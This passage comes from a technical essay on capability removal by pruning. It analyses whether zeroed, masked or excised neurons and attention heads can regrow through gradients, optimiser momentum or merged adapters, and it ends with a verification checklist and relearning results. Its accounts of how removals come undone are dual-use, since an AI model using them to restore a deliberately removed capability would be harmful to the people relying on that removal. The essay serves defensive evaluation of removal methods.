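Apply this to a removal. If the network fitted its data perfectly before, then the only error afterwards is the removed neuron's missing contribution. With squared loss, $\delta=-a(x)\,v_{\text{old}}$, where $a(x)$ is the old activation, and so

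$$M=-\,v_{\text{old}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,x\big]^{\top}$$

The only output direction of this matrix is that of $v_{\text{old}}$. Zeroing the read-in weights while leaving the write-out weights in place therefore leaves the neuron with the best possible starting point for relearning what it lost. Real networks have other errors too, so the match would be looser.

Evci and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, with zero write-out weights and non-zero read-in weights. They grew a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Without batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations), networks whose new neurons started with zero write-out weights reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for those with zero read-in weights and 92.9% for a network that had its full size from the start. With batch normalisation, the two arrangements did equally well.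 These results fit the algebra, but they are weak evidence about speed because they are final accuracies in networks that were still learning their task.

If the bias $b$ is left in place and is positive, a ReLU has slope 1 when $u$ is zero, so the read-in weights receive a gradient. This probably explains why zeroed filters grew back for He and colleagues, and apparently for Uzair, even though both used networks with ReLU. In a ResNet, batch normalisation follows each filter and adds a trainable shift, which acts as a bias, so a zeroed filter can grow back wherever the shift is positive. Batch normalisation also multiplies the gradient by a very large factor when all its inputs are zero, which Evci and colleagues warn can make the weights jump.

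### Zeroing both sides

When $u$, $b$ and $v$ are all zero and $f(0)=0$, all three gradients are zero whatever the training example. The gradient for $v$ has $f(0)$ as a factor, and the gradients for $u$ and $b$ have $v$ as a factor. The weights therefore stay at zero at every later step. The slope of ReLU at zero no longer matters, because it is multiplied by $v$.

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove this for stochastic gradient descent. They call a set of parameter values invariant if training can't leave it after entering, whatever the learning rate, batch size or order of the examples. For every hidden neuron, the parameter values with zero incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights form such a set if the activation function satisfies $f(0)=0$, as ReLU, GELU, SiLU and the hyperbolic tangent do. The result doesn't cover the logistic function, which is ½ at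 zero, so the outgoing weights $v$ would receive the gradient ½$\delta$ and begin to grow.

They also give a symmetry argument. If $f$ is an odd function, flipping the signs of all the neuron's weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The original and flipped weights coincide at zero, so the gradient there doesn't point toward either side. GELU and SiLU aren't odd, but they are nearly linear close to zero, which is enough for the argument.

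Chen and colleagues state the result for ordinary feed-forward networks and warn that it needs stricter conditions for neurons with residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it. In a transformer, that warning applies to the vector passed from layer to layer. The residual connection goes around the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer and does not affect the three gradients. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) identifies a different kind of trap in transformers with only attention layers. It is a low-dimensional set of parameters that gradient descent never leaves, though the result covers only a particular family of reasoning tasks.

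Pochinkov and Schoots zeroed the weights into and out of the neurons they removed, so plain gradient training would leave those neurons at zero, as if they had been deleted. Any recovery would have to come from other neurons. Weight decay doesn't change this, because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and a fraction of zero is zero. Treating zeroing as deletion assumes that the optimiser starts with no stored information from earlier gradients and that nobody attaches an adapter to the zeroed matrices.

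### How many steps it takes

The smallest possible neuron is enough to compare the cases. Let $y=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$ with single numbers for $u$ and $v$, the input $x=1$, the target 1, the loss $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. As long as $u$ is positive, each step is

$$u\leftarrow u+0.1\,(1-uv)\,v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+0.1\,(1-uv)\,u$$

If $u$ is held at 1 and $v$ starts at 0, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the target, so the output after $n$ steps is $1-0.9^n$. The output is 89.1% of the target after 21 steps and 90.2% after 22.

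| Start | What trains | Steps until the output reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $u=1$, $v=0$ | $v$ | 22 |
| $u=1$, $v=0$ | both | 15 |
| $u=0$, $v=1$, GELU instead of ReLU | $u$ | 26 |
| $u=0$, $v=1$, ReLU with slope 0 at zero | both | never |
| $u=v=0.01$ | both | 59 |
| $u=v=0$ | both | never |

When both weights start at 0.01, the output is 89.7% of the target after 58 steps and 91.6% after 59. Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. After 30 steps the output is only 3% of the target, so a tester who stopped then would wrongly conclude that the neuron was dead. The weights initially grow by about 10% per step, so starting them ten times smaller adds only about 24 steps. Even if they started at one millionth, the neuron would need only about 155 steps to reach 90% of the target.

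So setting weights to almost zero is very different from setting them to exactly zero, and the difference is even larger with other optimisers. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) studies a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the full learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the toy neuron passes 90% in 10 steps, whether it starts from 0.01 or from one millionth. It never moves from exactly zero, because the gradient there is zero and has no sign.

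*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds something similar for attention. It compares gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across its directions. In a one-layer model with simplified attention and small starting weights, gradient flow learns one head at a time, with long waits in between, while the Muon-like updates train all the heads at once. This result also applies only to small weights, not to zeroed ones. If a neuron's row in the gradient matrix is all zeros, its row in the evened-out update is all zeros too.

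Could the noise of training keep a nearly silent neuron silent? Chen and colleagues show that it sometimes does. For a neuron with one input and one output, trained with random errors added to the targets, they derive a condition for small weights to be drawn towards zero:

$$\frac{f'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2}>\frac{\left|\sum_i x_i y_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\zeta$ is the size of the noise, and the right-hand side measures how much the neuron would help fit the data. With a single training example $x=y=1$, a slope of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, $\zeta$ would have to exceed 4.5, more than four times the target. A relearning test trains directly on what the neuron used to do, which makes the right-hand side large, so I wouldn't count on noise as a safeguard. Chen and colleagues also note that when the learning rate drops, the zero state can stop attracting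 nearby weights and start repelling them.

### Why the surviving half does not wear away

Further training might be expected to erode the read-in weights of a neuron that no longer does anything. Under gradient flow it can't make them shorter. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that for every neuron with a ReLU, a leaky ReLU or no non-linear function at all,

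$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\right)=0$$

where the bias, if there is one, counts as part of $u$. The proof takes two lines with the gradients above. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient and adding up gives $(v\cdot\delta)\,f'(z)\,z$ for the read-in side and $(v\cdot\delta)\,f(z)$ for the write-out side. For ReLU, $f(z)=f'(z)\,z$, so the two sums are equal, and the two squared lengths change at the same rate.

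Once an engineer sets $v$ to zero, $\lVert u\rVert^2=\lVert u_{\text{start}}\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$ from then on. The read-in weights can change direction, but their length can't drop below its value at the removal. Fine-tuning on harmless data first would therefore be a poor way to remove the leftover read-in weights.

The rule is only approximate when training takes discrete steps. Marcotte and colleagues show that the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the learning rate, as long as the gradients stay bounded. In the toy run where both weights train from $u=1$ and $v=0$, the difference $u^2-v^2$ falls from 1 to 0.956 in 15 steps, at a learning rate far higher than anyone would use on a language model. They found almost no such conservation laws for their simplified Adam, so the surviving half has no comparable guarantee under Adam, which is the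 more usual choice for language models. The theorem also doesn't cover GELU or SiLU.

Weight decay shrinks the leftover weights, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps of decay reduce them by 0.2%.

The invariant set proves that a neuron whose weights are all exactly zero stays at zero. The conservation law isn't enough to prove this, because it allows $u$ and $v$ to grow as long as they grow together, which they do when they start at 0.01.

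### Gated layers

In a gated feed-forward layer, let $p$ be a unit's gate vector, $q$ its up vector and $v$ its write-out vector. The unit adds

$$v\;f(p\cdot x)\,(q\cdot x)$$

and in the Llama models $f$ is SiLU and there are no biases. The three gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=f(p\cdot x)\,(q\cdot x)\,\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}=(v\cdot\delta)\,f(p\cdot x)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=(v\cdot\delta)\,f'(p\cdot x)\,(q\cdot x)\,x$$

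Zeroing any one of the three vectors makes the unit's output zero, and the zeroed vector is then the only one that receives a gradient at the first step. For $v$ and $q$ this follows directly from the formulas. For $p$ it holds because SiLU has slope ½ at zero. *UniControl* (2023), which extends ControlNet to several kinds of control at once, describes the same order in a product of a zero factor and a non-zero one, where the zero factor changes first and the other can change only after that.

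If any two of the three vectors are zero, every gradient contains a zero factor, so the unit stays disabled. This makes a gated unit a little easier to disable permanently than a plain neuron, because an engineer can leave one vector untouched. But zeroing all three is more careful, because the remaining vector still holds information about the old function. It also prevents regrowth in some variants of the layer. For example, if the gate used the logistic function, which is ½ at zero, a unit with only $p$ and $v$ at zero would grow back through $v$.

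*LLaMA Pro* (2024), a method for adding layers to a trained Llama model, covers both the stuck case and the live one. The new blocks must leave the output unchanged at first. An earlier proposal achieved this by zeroing the scale of the normalisation step before the layer, so that the layer receives only zeros. In a gated layer, $p\cdot x$ and $q\cdot x$ are then both zero, and the paper derives that the gradient on the scale is zero too. *LLaMA Pro* therefore zeroes the output matrix after the attention heads and the matrix that holds the write-out vectors instead, and keeps copied weights everywhere else.

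The method added 8 of these blocks to the 32 in Llama 2 7B, froze the original ones and trained the new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The score on HumanEval rose from 13.1% to 28.7%. This shows that silent units with intact read-in weights can become useful in a real language model. It doesn't show how fast a removed skill would return, because this was new learning with a very large amount of training.

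### Attention heads

An attention head has four matrices. The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much each position matters, and the value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head adds. Writing $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, the head adds to it

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

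where $d$ is the length of the query vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The value and output matrices form a product, just like the two sides of a neuron without a non-linear function:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_jW_V\Big)^{\!\top}\delta_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^{\!\top}\delta_i\,W_O^{\top}$$

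The query and key matrices form a second product inside the softmax. Their gradients depend on how the loss would change if the head shifted its attention. If $W_VW_O$ is zero, such a shift doesn't change the loss, so their gradients are zero. This gives the following cases for heads without biases.

| Set to zero | What the head adds | What receives a gradient at first | Under plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
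| Output | Nothing | Output | Grows back, with the old attention pattern to start from |
| Value | Nothing | Value | Grows back, likewise |
| Value and output | Nothing | Nothing | Stuck |
| Query only | A plain average over positions | Query, value and output | The attention pattern can grow back |
| Query and key | A plain average over positions | Value and output | The pattern is stuck, but the head goes on learning |

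In the last row, query and key are both zero, so all the scores are equal and the head averages over every position it can see. The gradient on each of these matrices has the other as a factor, so neither can recover, and the head can never again pick out particular positions. This may remove a capability that depends on finding a particular word. But the head still produces output, its value and output matrices are intact and trainable, and an average over the text can still carry information about, say, its topic.

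Zeroing a head's output block is the most natural edit and the easiest to reverse, because everything that computed the old signal is still running. Marcotte and colleagues prove that gradient flow conserves $W_V^{\top}W_V-W_OW_O^{\top}$ for each head, and the corresponding difference for the query and key matrices. So once the output matrix is zero, the value matrix can grow but not shrink, like a neuron's read-in weights. Their analysis leaves out normalisation layers, and they don't know whether parallel heads obey further conservation laws.

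Zeroing a head's value and output matrices together prevents the head from growing back, but in many recent models several heads share one value matrix, and zeroing it would silence all of them. To remove just one of those heads, an engineer can zero only its output block, which grows back under further training. The only way to keep the head out is then to delete or mask it.

### Scattered single zeros

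Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights and leaves the weights around them working. The gradient for a weight connecting input $j$ to neuron $i$ is the input's value times the error signal at the neuron. Neither factor contains the weight, so a zeroed weight receives a gradient as soon as some example makes both factors non-zero, which nearly always happens in a working network.

A weight is stuck only if everything on one side of it is dead, which is very unlikely to happen by accident in a large model. If someone zeroed 95% of all weights at random, the chance that a neuron with 4,096 write-out weights would lose all of them is about 1 in 10⁹¹. Pruning by size isn't random and can empty a weak neuron, especially in a small network, but most scattered zeros can still change.

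One published observation seems to contradict this, but I think the pruning mask explains it. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove the influence of deleted training data on which weights a pruned network had lost. They report that zero-valued parameters stay unchanged under most unlearning algorithms, so they give the pruned weights new random values before unlearning. They also say that pruned parameters are frozen during training, and their update formula multiplies every new value by the mask. I think the same weights would have moved without the mask, as Uzair's did.

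## Making a deletion survive storage and further training

A neuron whose weights are all exactly zero stays at zero under plain gradient training, but ordinary engineering steps can undo the deletion. The saved file may still contain the old values, the optimiser may change the zeros even without a gradient, and a later edit may overwrite them.

### What the saved file contains

A PyTorch mask preserves the old values even during fine-tuning. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.prune* shows that the library multiplies `weight_orig`, the stored copy of the unpruned weights, by the mask before every forward pass. The masked entries therefore get a gradient of zero, and fine-tuning changes them only slightly, through weight decay and left-over momentum. Someone who lifts the mask after a long fine-tuning run gets the removed neurons back nearly as they were, although the weights around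 them have changed.

A network may also keep depending on parts that are restored with their old values. In one experiment from *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019), the researchers zeroed some filters of an image network for part of training and then restored the saved values. Accuracy fell when they removed the same filters again at the end of training, but not in the main version of the experiment, which didn't restore the old values. The two versions also differed in how they treated batch normalisation and in which filters they zeroed, so this is only a rough parallel to lifting a mask.

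The `remove` command replaces masked weights with zeros that an optimiser can change, although PyTorch's documentation calls them "permanently pruned". It handles only one named tensor at a time. In the tutorial, Paganini masks some of a layer's weights and three of its six biases, then calls `remove` for the weights alone, so the layer still contains `bias_orig` with all six values, including the three masked ones.

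The code that Uzair posted helps explain why his pruned network recovered so well. He describes losing 70% of the filters in each layer, but the filters are on axis 0 of each weight tensor, and his code prunes along axis 1, which holds the input channels. It therefore zeroed the weights that connect each layer to most of the previous layer's features, while the filters that compute those features kept working. Zeroed weights in that position get a gradient at the first training step, whatever the biases are.

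### Holding zeros in place

Freezing only the zeroed weights is difficult. In *CNN Filter pruning methods in PyTorch*, a forum thread, a user reports that pruned weights became non-zero during retraining. The reply explains that PyTorch can only freeze a whole matrix, and suggests setting the unwanted gradients to zero before each optimiser step. This works for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, as another user found in *Updating Selected parameters in each epoch*. Freezing the whole matrix can also fail, because the optimiser checks whether a parameter has a stored gradient rather than whether it is frozen, according to an answer in *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*. A leftover gradient can therefore keep changing a frozen matrix.

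Writing the zeros back after every optimiser step is more reliable. *DSD* (Han, Mao and colleagues, 2016) does this during the sparse phase of training by multiplying the updated weights by the mask. This only helps developers who control the training, since a recipient of the model can leave out the multiplication.

### Left-over momentum in Adam

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times a ratio. The numerator is a running average of the weight's past gradients (the momentum), and the denominator is the square root of a running average of the squared gradients. Zeroing a neuron's weights during training does not reset either average, so the momentum keeps moving the weights for a while, even if every new gradient is exactly zero.

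*Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (2026) reports a "zombie-weight bug" in which pruned weights became non-zero at the first Adam update. Clearing the momentum might not have fixed it, because a zeroed weight with live neighbours also gets new gradients. Momentum is the main danger, though, for a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

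How far can it move such a neuron? PyTorch's default settings multiply the first average by 0.9 and the second by 0.999 at each step. Let $m$ and $s$ be the two averages at the moment of removal and $\eta$ the learning rate. If all later gradients are zero, the total movement of a weight is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\eta\,\frac{0.9^{k}\,|m|}{\sqrt{0.999^{k}\,s}}\;\approx\;9\,\eta\,\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{s}}$$

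The ratio $|m|/\sqrt{s}$ is 1 when the gradient has been constant for a long time, so the weight drifts by about nine learning rates. Gradients usually change sign often, which makes the ratio and the drift much smaller. Rare gradients are an exception, and *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimiser, gives a higher limit on the step size for them. If a weight's only recent gradient came just before the removal, the ratio is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, and the drift is about 29 learning rates.

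At a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight nine times the learning rate is 0.00018. If the neuron's old weights were around 0.02, its input and output weights are now about 1% of their old size, and its contribution is less than 0.01% of what it was. That is too small to show up in an accuracy test, but the weights are no longer exactly zero, so the neuron can receive gradients and its weights can grow.

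Adam also speeds up that growth because its update divides out the size of the gradients. Even tiny weights can move by about one learning rate per step from the start, and could be back at 0.02 after roughly 1,000 steps.

If nobody resets the optimiser, the old average of squared gradients delays the recovery of zeroed weights but doesn't prevent it. With new gradients 1% as large as the old ones, the first updates are only about 1% of the learning rate, and the denominator in the update takes about 1,400 steps to halve.

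*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) measured how much several optimisers changed neurons that were inactive for a whole batch of images. Adam changed them the most, which the paper attributes to stale momentum.

Starting a new optimiser after the removal solves the problem for a fully zeroed neuron, because both averages are then zero and stay there. Developers who zero weights and resume the same run need to do this, but someone who downloads only the weights starts with a new optimiser anyway. Resetting the momentum matters most for this purpose. In reinforcement learning, however, where resets are meant to help the model learn, *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that resetting only the momentum was ineffective and that resetting both averages worked best.

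The step counter should also be reset, because Adam uses it to correct running averages that include only a few gradients. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) resets it for regrown weights, so their first update is about the size of the learning rate. With the old counter, it would be about 3.2 times the learning rate.

### Adapters that fill the zeros

After fine-tuning with LoRA, engineers often merge the adapter by adding the product of its two thin matrices to the frozen weight matrix. This product normally has non-zero entries everywhere, so merging makes scattered zeroed weights non-zero. It can also give non-zero weights to a neuron that plain training would have left at zero.

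Suppose all of neuron C's weights in the toy layer are zero, and an engineer attaches the smallest possible adapter to the write-out weights. The adapter has one random number per neuron, say 0.5 for A, −1 for B and 2 for C, and one vector shared by all three neurons, which starts at (0, 0). For the input (2, 1), the activations are 3, 1 and 0, and the output is (3, 2) instead of the intact layer's (9, 4). One training step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the shared vector to (0.3, 0.1). Merging the adapter then adds 2 × (0.3, 0.1) = (0.6, 0.2) to C's write-out weights, a fifth of their old value of (3, 1), even though C contributed nothing to the output. If C's random number were −2, its write-out weights would move the same distance away from their old value.

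Whether C becomes active again depends on its read-in weights. The results below follow from the gradient rules, assuming that every matrix has an adapter and that, as is usual, the adapter's thin matrix nearer the input starts at random values and the other starts at zero.

| What is zeroed | With adapters on all matrices |
|---|---|
| Plain neuron with GELU or SiLU, both sides | Can grow back |
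| Plain neuron with ReLU, both sides and bias | Gets write-out weights but stays silent |
| Gated unit, write-out vector and either the gate or the up vector | Can grow back |
| Gated unit, gate and up vectors, with or without the write-out vector | Stays silent |
| Attention head, value and output matrices | Can grow back |
| Any of these, excised | Has no entries to fill |

Zeroing any two of a gated unit's vectors keeps it disabled under plain training. With adapters attached, the gate and up vectors must both be zero. Even that fails if the adapters' initialization is reversed, because the shared part of the adapter then changes the gate and up vectors. An attention head stays disabled if no adapter is attached to the output matrix.

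### Excising neurons, and widening the model again

Excision avoids all these failures, provided that it leaves the model's function unchanged. *Squeeze-Release* (Denkin, Åkerholm and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rules for rewriting a masked network as a smaller one. If nothing reads a neuron's output, the rules delete the neuron. If a neuron's read-in weights are all zero but its bias is not, it still outputs a constant. For example, if C had zero read-in weights and a bias of 2, it would add 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2) to every output. Deleting C would then require adding (6, 2) to the layer's output bias to keep the outputs unchanged.

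Narrowing the vector that passes between layers is harder, because many models rescale it with LayerNorm, which uses the mean and variance of all its entries. Denkin and colleagues remove entries that have become constant and that the next layer doesn't read. They store the number of removed entries, their sum and the sum of their squares to reconstruct the original mean and variance exactly. Across all their rewrites of the image network ConvNeXt-Tiny, the final scores changed by at most 0.000001.

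Few scattered zeros can be cut out of a model's weight matrices. Denkin and colleagues pruned a small vision transformer until 82% of its 22 million parameters were zero. The exact rewrite then made the model only 12% smaller, because most zeros were in rows and columns that also contained non-zero weights. About 15.5 million zeros remained in the smaller matrices, where further training could change them. A removal meant to last should therefore target whole neurons and attention heads from the start.

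Some software also requires every layer to have the same width. If an engineer pads the narrower matrices with zeros to meet this requirement, the deleted neurons are restored as zeroed neurons.

A recipient can widen an excised model. Denkin and colleagues list several published methods for adding neurons without changing a network's output, including Net2Net and GradMax. The new neurons provide room for the capability but don't restore the deleted values, so the recipient still needs suitable data and training. Excision therefore guarantees that the deleted values are absent from the file, but it doesn't limit what someone can train into the model later.

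### Pruning methods that let zeros return

Several pruning methods deliberately let zeroed weights regrow, and their results show that the regrown weights become useful. Han and colleagues train a network normally, remove its smallest weights and retrain the rest while holding the removed weights at zero. They then let the removed weights change again, starting from zero, and train the whole network at a tenth of the original learning rate. They removed 30% of the weights in nearly every layer of three image classifiers. The table shows error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

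| Network | Original | Retrained with zeros fixed | After zeros return | Original trained for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.5% | 28.2% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.1% | 30.6% | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 23.6% |

The last column shows that extra training explains only part of the gain. In the GoogLeNet layer that Han and colleagues examined, the returning weights spread out around zero, while the distribution of the other weights hardly changed.

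He and colleagues cut the regrown filters out again at the end, which shows how much accuracy the network loses without them. ResNet-110 lost only 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 after they removed 30% of its filters. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 fell from 70.3% to 67.1%, and one pretrained ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% to 62.1%, a drop they couldn't explain. In *CR-SFP*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the lost accuracy to a mismatch between the network during training, which includes the regrown filters, and the final network, which lacks them. They trained the two versions to give matching outputs and raised the ResNet-18 result to 69.2%.

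Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, choose which connections return. Their method, RigL, keeps the number of non-zero weights constant. Every 100 steps it removes some of the smallest weights and activates the missing connections with the largest gradients, starting them at zero. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the full network reaches 76.8% accuracy:

| Share of weights at zero | Zeros fixed | Random zeros return | Zeros with the largest gradients return |
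|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70.6% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| 90% | 65.8% | 69.6% | 72.0% |

Gradient size thus helps predict which zeros are worth reviving. *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (2019) uses the momentum of the missing weights for the same purpose, so the momentum that causes accidental regrowth in Adam also helps show where regrowth would be useful. An engineer checking a removal can use RigL's criterion in reverse, by measuring the gradients at the removed entries on the forget set.

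Denkin and colleagues found further evidence that the returning weights are useful to the network. They repeatedly pruned ConvNeXt-Tiny, cut out the zeroed weights they could, and let the remaining zeros train. The network went through about 97 rounds of pruning on average, compared with 3.6 when the zeros stayed fixed. Starting the zeroed weights at small random values worked about as well as starting them at zero, and Evci's team also found no benefit from other starting values.

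PruneTrain, an earlier method, assumed that pruned weights almost never become nonzero again. This may be true of some zeros but not others, since a channel whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero can't regrow, while a single zero among nonzero weights can.

None of these experiments measured how fast a removed capability returns. They mostly removed small weights, trained on the full dataset and reported final accuracy. They do show that training can update zeroed weights that are left trainable, so we can't count on those weights staying at zero.

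### Unlearning in models with many zeros

Pruning a model can also make later unlearning less effective. In *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested three unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using TOFU's fictional authors. All three worked less well as the share of pruned weights rose, with each of the three pruning methods tested. The researchers attribute this to the pruned weights being frozen at zero, which leaves fewer weights for unlearning to change. They freeze these weights by keeping the pruning mask on during unlearning; a zero value alone would not freeze them. Their own method directs the updates to the surviving weights with the largest squared gradients on the forget set.

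They also give an example in which unlearning came before pruning instead of after. The unlearned model gave a wrong name for one of the authors, but after pruning, with no further training, it gave the right one. A shortage of trainable weights can't explain this, because the model hadn't yet been pruned when it was unlearned. Perhaps pruning erased some of the small changes that had suppressed the name. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to test a model again after compressing it.

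Most unlearning updates leave zeros unchanged, so Xiao and colleagues give pruned weights new random values. Their concern is the positions of the zeros. They set 60% of the weights to zero in two ResNet-18 models, one trained on all the data and the other trained without 5% of it. Only about 58% of the pruned positions overlapped, and they conclude that the positions depend on the data. The figure is weak evidence. If it means the share of one model's pruned positions that the other model also pruned, two random masks would overlap by 60%. A fairer comparison would include two models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

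The procedure revives the pruned weights, applies an unlearning method to the whole network, and restores the positions whose weights have become largest. After several rounds, it prunes the model back to its original share of zeros. This makes sense when someone has a right to have their data's influence on the mask removed. Using it on a model with a removed capability would be risky, because it makes the deleted positions trainable again.

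The positions can also matter for security. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Roots Beneath the Cut* that the positions of zeroed weights in image generators can help someone restore an erased concept without retraining. As a defence, they propose filling the zeros with small random noise so that the edited weights look like the others. The noise has to be strong enough to hide the positions, but too much can undo the removal or damage the images.

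Hiding zeros with small noise can make a deleted neuron trainable again. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all exactly zero receives no gradients and cannot grow, but it can once both sets contain small noise. Denkin and colleagues fill zeros with small noise specifically to make them trainable. The noise makes little difference to scattered zeros, most of which can regrow anyway, but for a fully zeroed neuron it removes the main advantage of zeroing, which is that the neuron cannot regrow. Excision avoids this trade-off because it leaves no zeros to locate, although the matrix sizes still show how many neurons each layer has lost.

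### Comparing the three operations directly

No published experiment appears to fine-tune masked, zeroed and excised versions of one model in the same way. Uzair's forum post comes closest, but it has no excised version and reports no figures. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers would choose the neurons once, using a forget set and a retain set, and prepare these versions:

| Version | Expected recovery |
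|---|---|
| Excised | By takeover only |
| All weights of the neurons zeroed | Same as excised |
| Masked, with the mask left on | Same as excised |
| Only the write-out weights zeroed | Faster, through regrowth in place |
| Excised, then widened with new neurons | Between the excised version and the one with intact read-in weights |
| Masked, with the mask lifted | Complete before any training |

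The first three rows should match because the surviving weights get the same gradients in each version. Each version needs a new optimiser and the same examples in the same order. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, should be off because the random numbers would differ between matrices of different sizes. Rounding errors can still build up over a long run, so each version needs several random seeds. If the three curves differ by more than runs with different seeds do, the code probably has a bug.

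The gap between the excised version and the one with zeroed write-out weights would show how much regrowth in place contributes, which nobody seems to have measured for a removed capability. Researchers could also zero the regrown weights again after fine-tuning. Any capability lost would have depended on regrowth, and any that remained would be due to takeover. Another run with adapters would test the predictions about gated units. As in any relearning test, the original model and a reference model should get the same fine-tuning.

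### Checklist for a removal

1. Compare the outputs of the masked and the final model on the same inputs, including some from the forget set. In 32-bit arithmetic, the differences should be around one hundred-thousandth or less. A larger difference suggests that the engineer deleted the wrong row or dropped a bias.
2. With all masks off, compute the gradients at any removed entries that still exist, on both the forget set and ordinary data. For a fully zeroed neuron they should be exactly zero. Any entry with a non-zero gradient can regrow.
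3. Create a new optimiser after the edit, so that both averages and the step counter start again. Take one training step and confirm that the removed entries are still exactly zero. If later training will use adapters, attach them, train for a few dozen steps, merge them and look again.
4. Open the saved file and list the name and shape of every tensor. Names ending in `_orig` or `_mask` mean that old values may still be there. Check that each deleted neuron or head is missing from all of its matrices, and keep earlier checkpoints and optimiser files out of the release.
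5. Repeat these checks, along with the relearning test, after every later merge, compression or conversion.

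## How the remaining parameters relearn a deleted function

Once an engineer has deleted the neurons behind a capability, further training can restore it only by adjusting the remaining parameters to perform the lost function. How quickly this happens depends on how much of that function the rest of the network already computes.

### What the survivors have to work with

Trained networks often compute nearly the same thing in several places. Suppose the toy layer had a fourth neuron, D, with read-in weights (−0.5, 2), half of C's. D's activation would always be half of C's. If C were deleted, training would only have to add (6, 2) to D's write-out weights to restore the layer's original output for every input. Neuron A could not restore it for every input.

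A neuron that merely responds to related inputs can also reproduce much of the deleted neuron's output. If D instead has the read-in weights (0, 4), it ignores the first number. For the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3), C's activations were 2 and 11, and D's are 4 and 12. Multiplying D's by 0.875 gives 3.5 and 10.5. The first value is much too high, but the total squared error is only 2% of what it was with nothing in C's place.

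An engineer can estimate this before any retraining. Let $a(x)$ be the removed neuron's activation and $h_s(x)$ the activations of the survivors in the same layer. If training changes only the survivors' write-out weights, the smallest share of the lost signal that it can leave unrepaired is

$$\rho=\min_{c}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(x)-\sum_s c_s h_s(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)^2\big]}$$

This is an ordinary linear regression on the forget set. It needs many more examples than the layer has neurons, or the fit will be perfect but meaningless. A value near zero indicates that takeover will be easy. A high value is less informative, because training can also change the read-in weights, and other layers can contribute.

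The model has even less to relearn when its earlier layers are intact. Suppose the early layers identify an athlete's sport as basketball, and the later layers turn this into the word "basketball". If a removal damages only the later layers, the activations still contain the answer, and the model only has to learn a new way to read it out.

Sometimes another part of the network takes over a deleted function without any training. Pochinkov and Schoots prune in small steps and recalculate each neuron's importance after every step, partly because a neuron that contributed little before the first cut may matter a lot after it.

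### Removing place names from DistilBERT

Lo and colleagues ran an early experiment on what happens to a concept after its neurons are removed. They fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, for three epochs to pick out names in news text. The training data had 14,987 sentences with labels for people, places, organisations and other names.

To find the neurons for place names, they used a second dataset, in which each word has a concept label. For each label $z$ they calculated $q(z)$, the average activation of every neuron on words with that label, and then scored the neurons by

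$$r(z)=\sum_{z'\neq z}\lvert q(z)-q(z')\rvert$$

With only two labels, place names and everything else, the score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on place names and its average on other words. They zeroed the top half of the ranking and retrained the model on the original task with the original settings. The F1 scores for names of all kinds, averaged over three runs, were:

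| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

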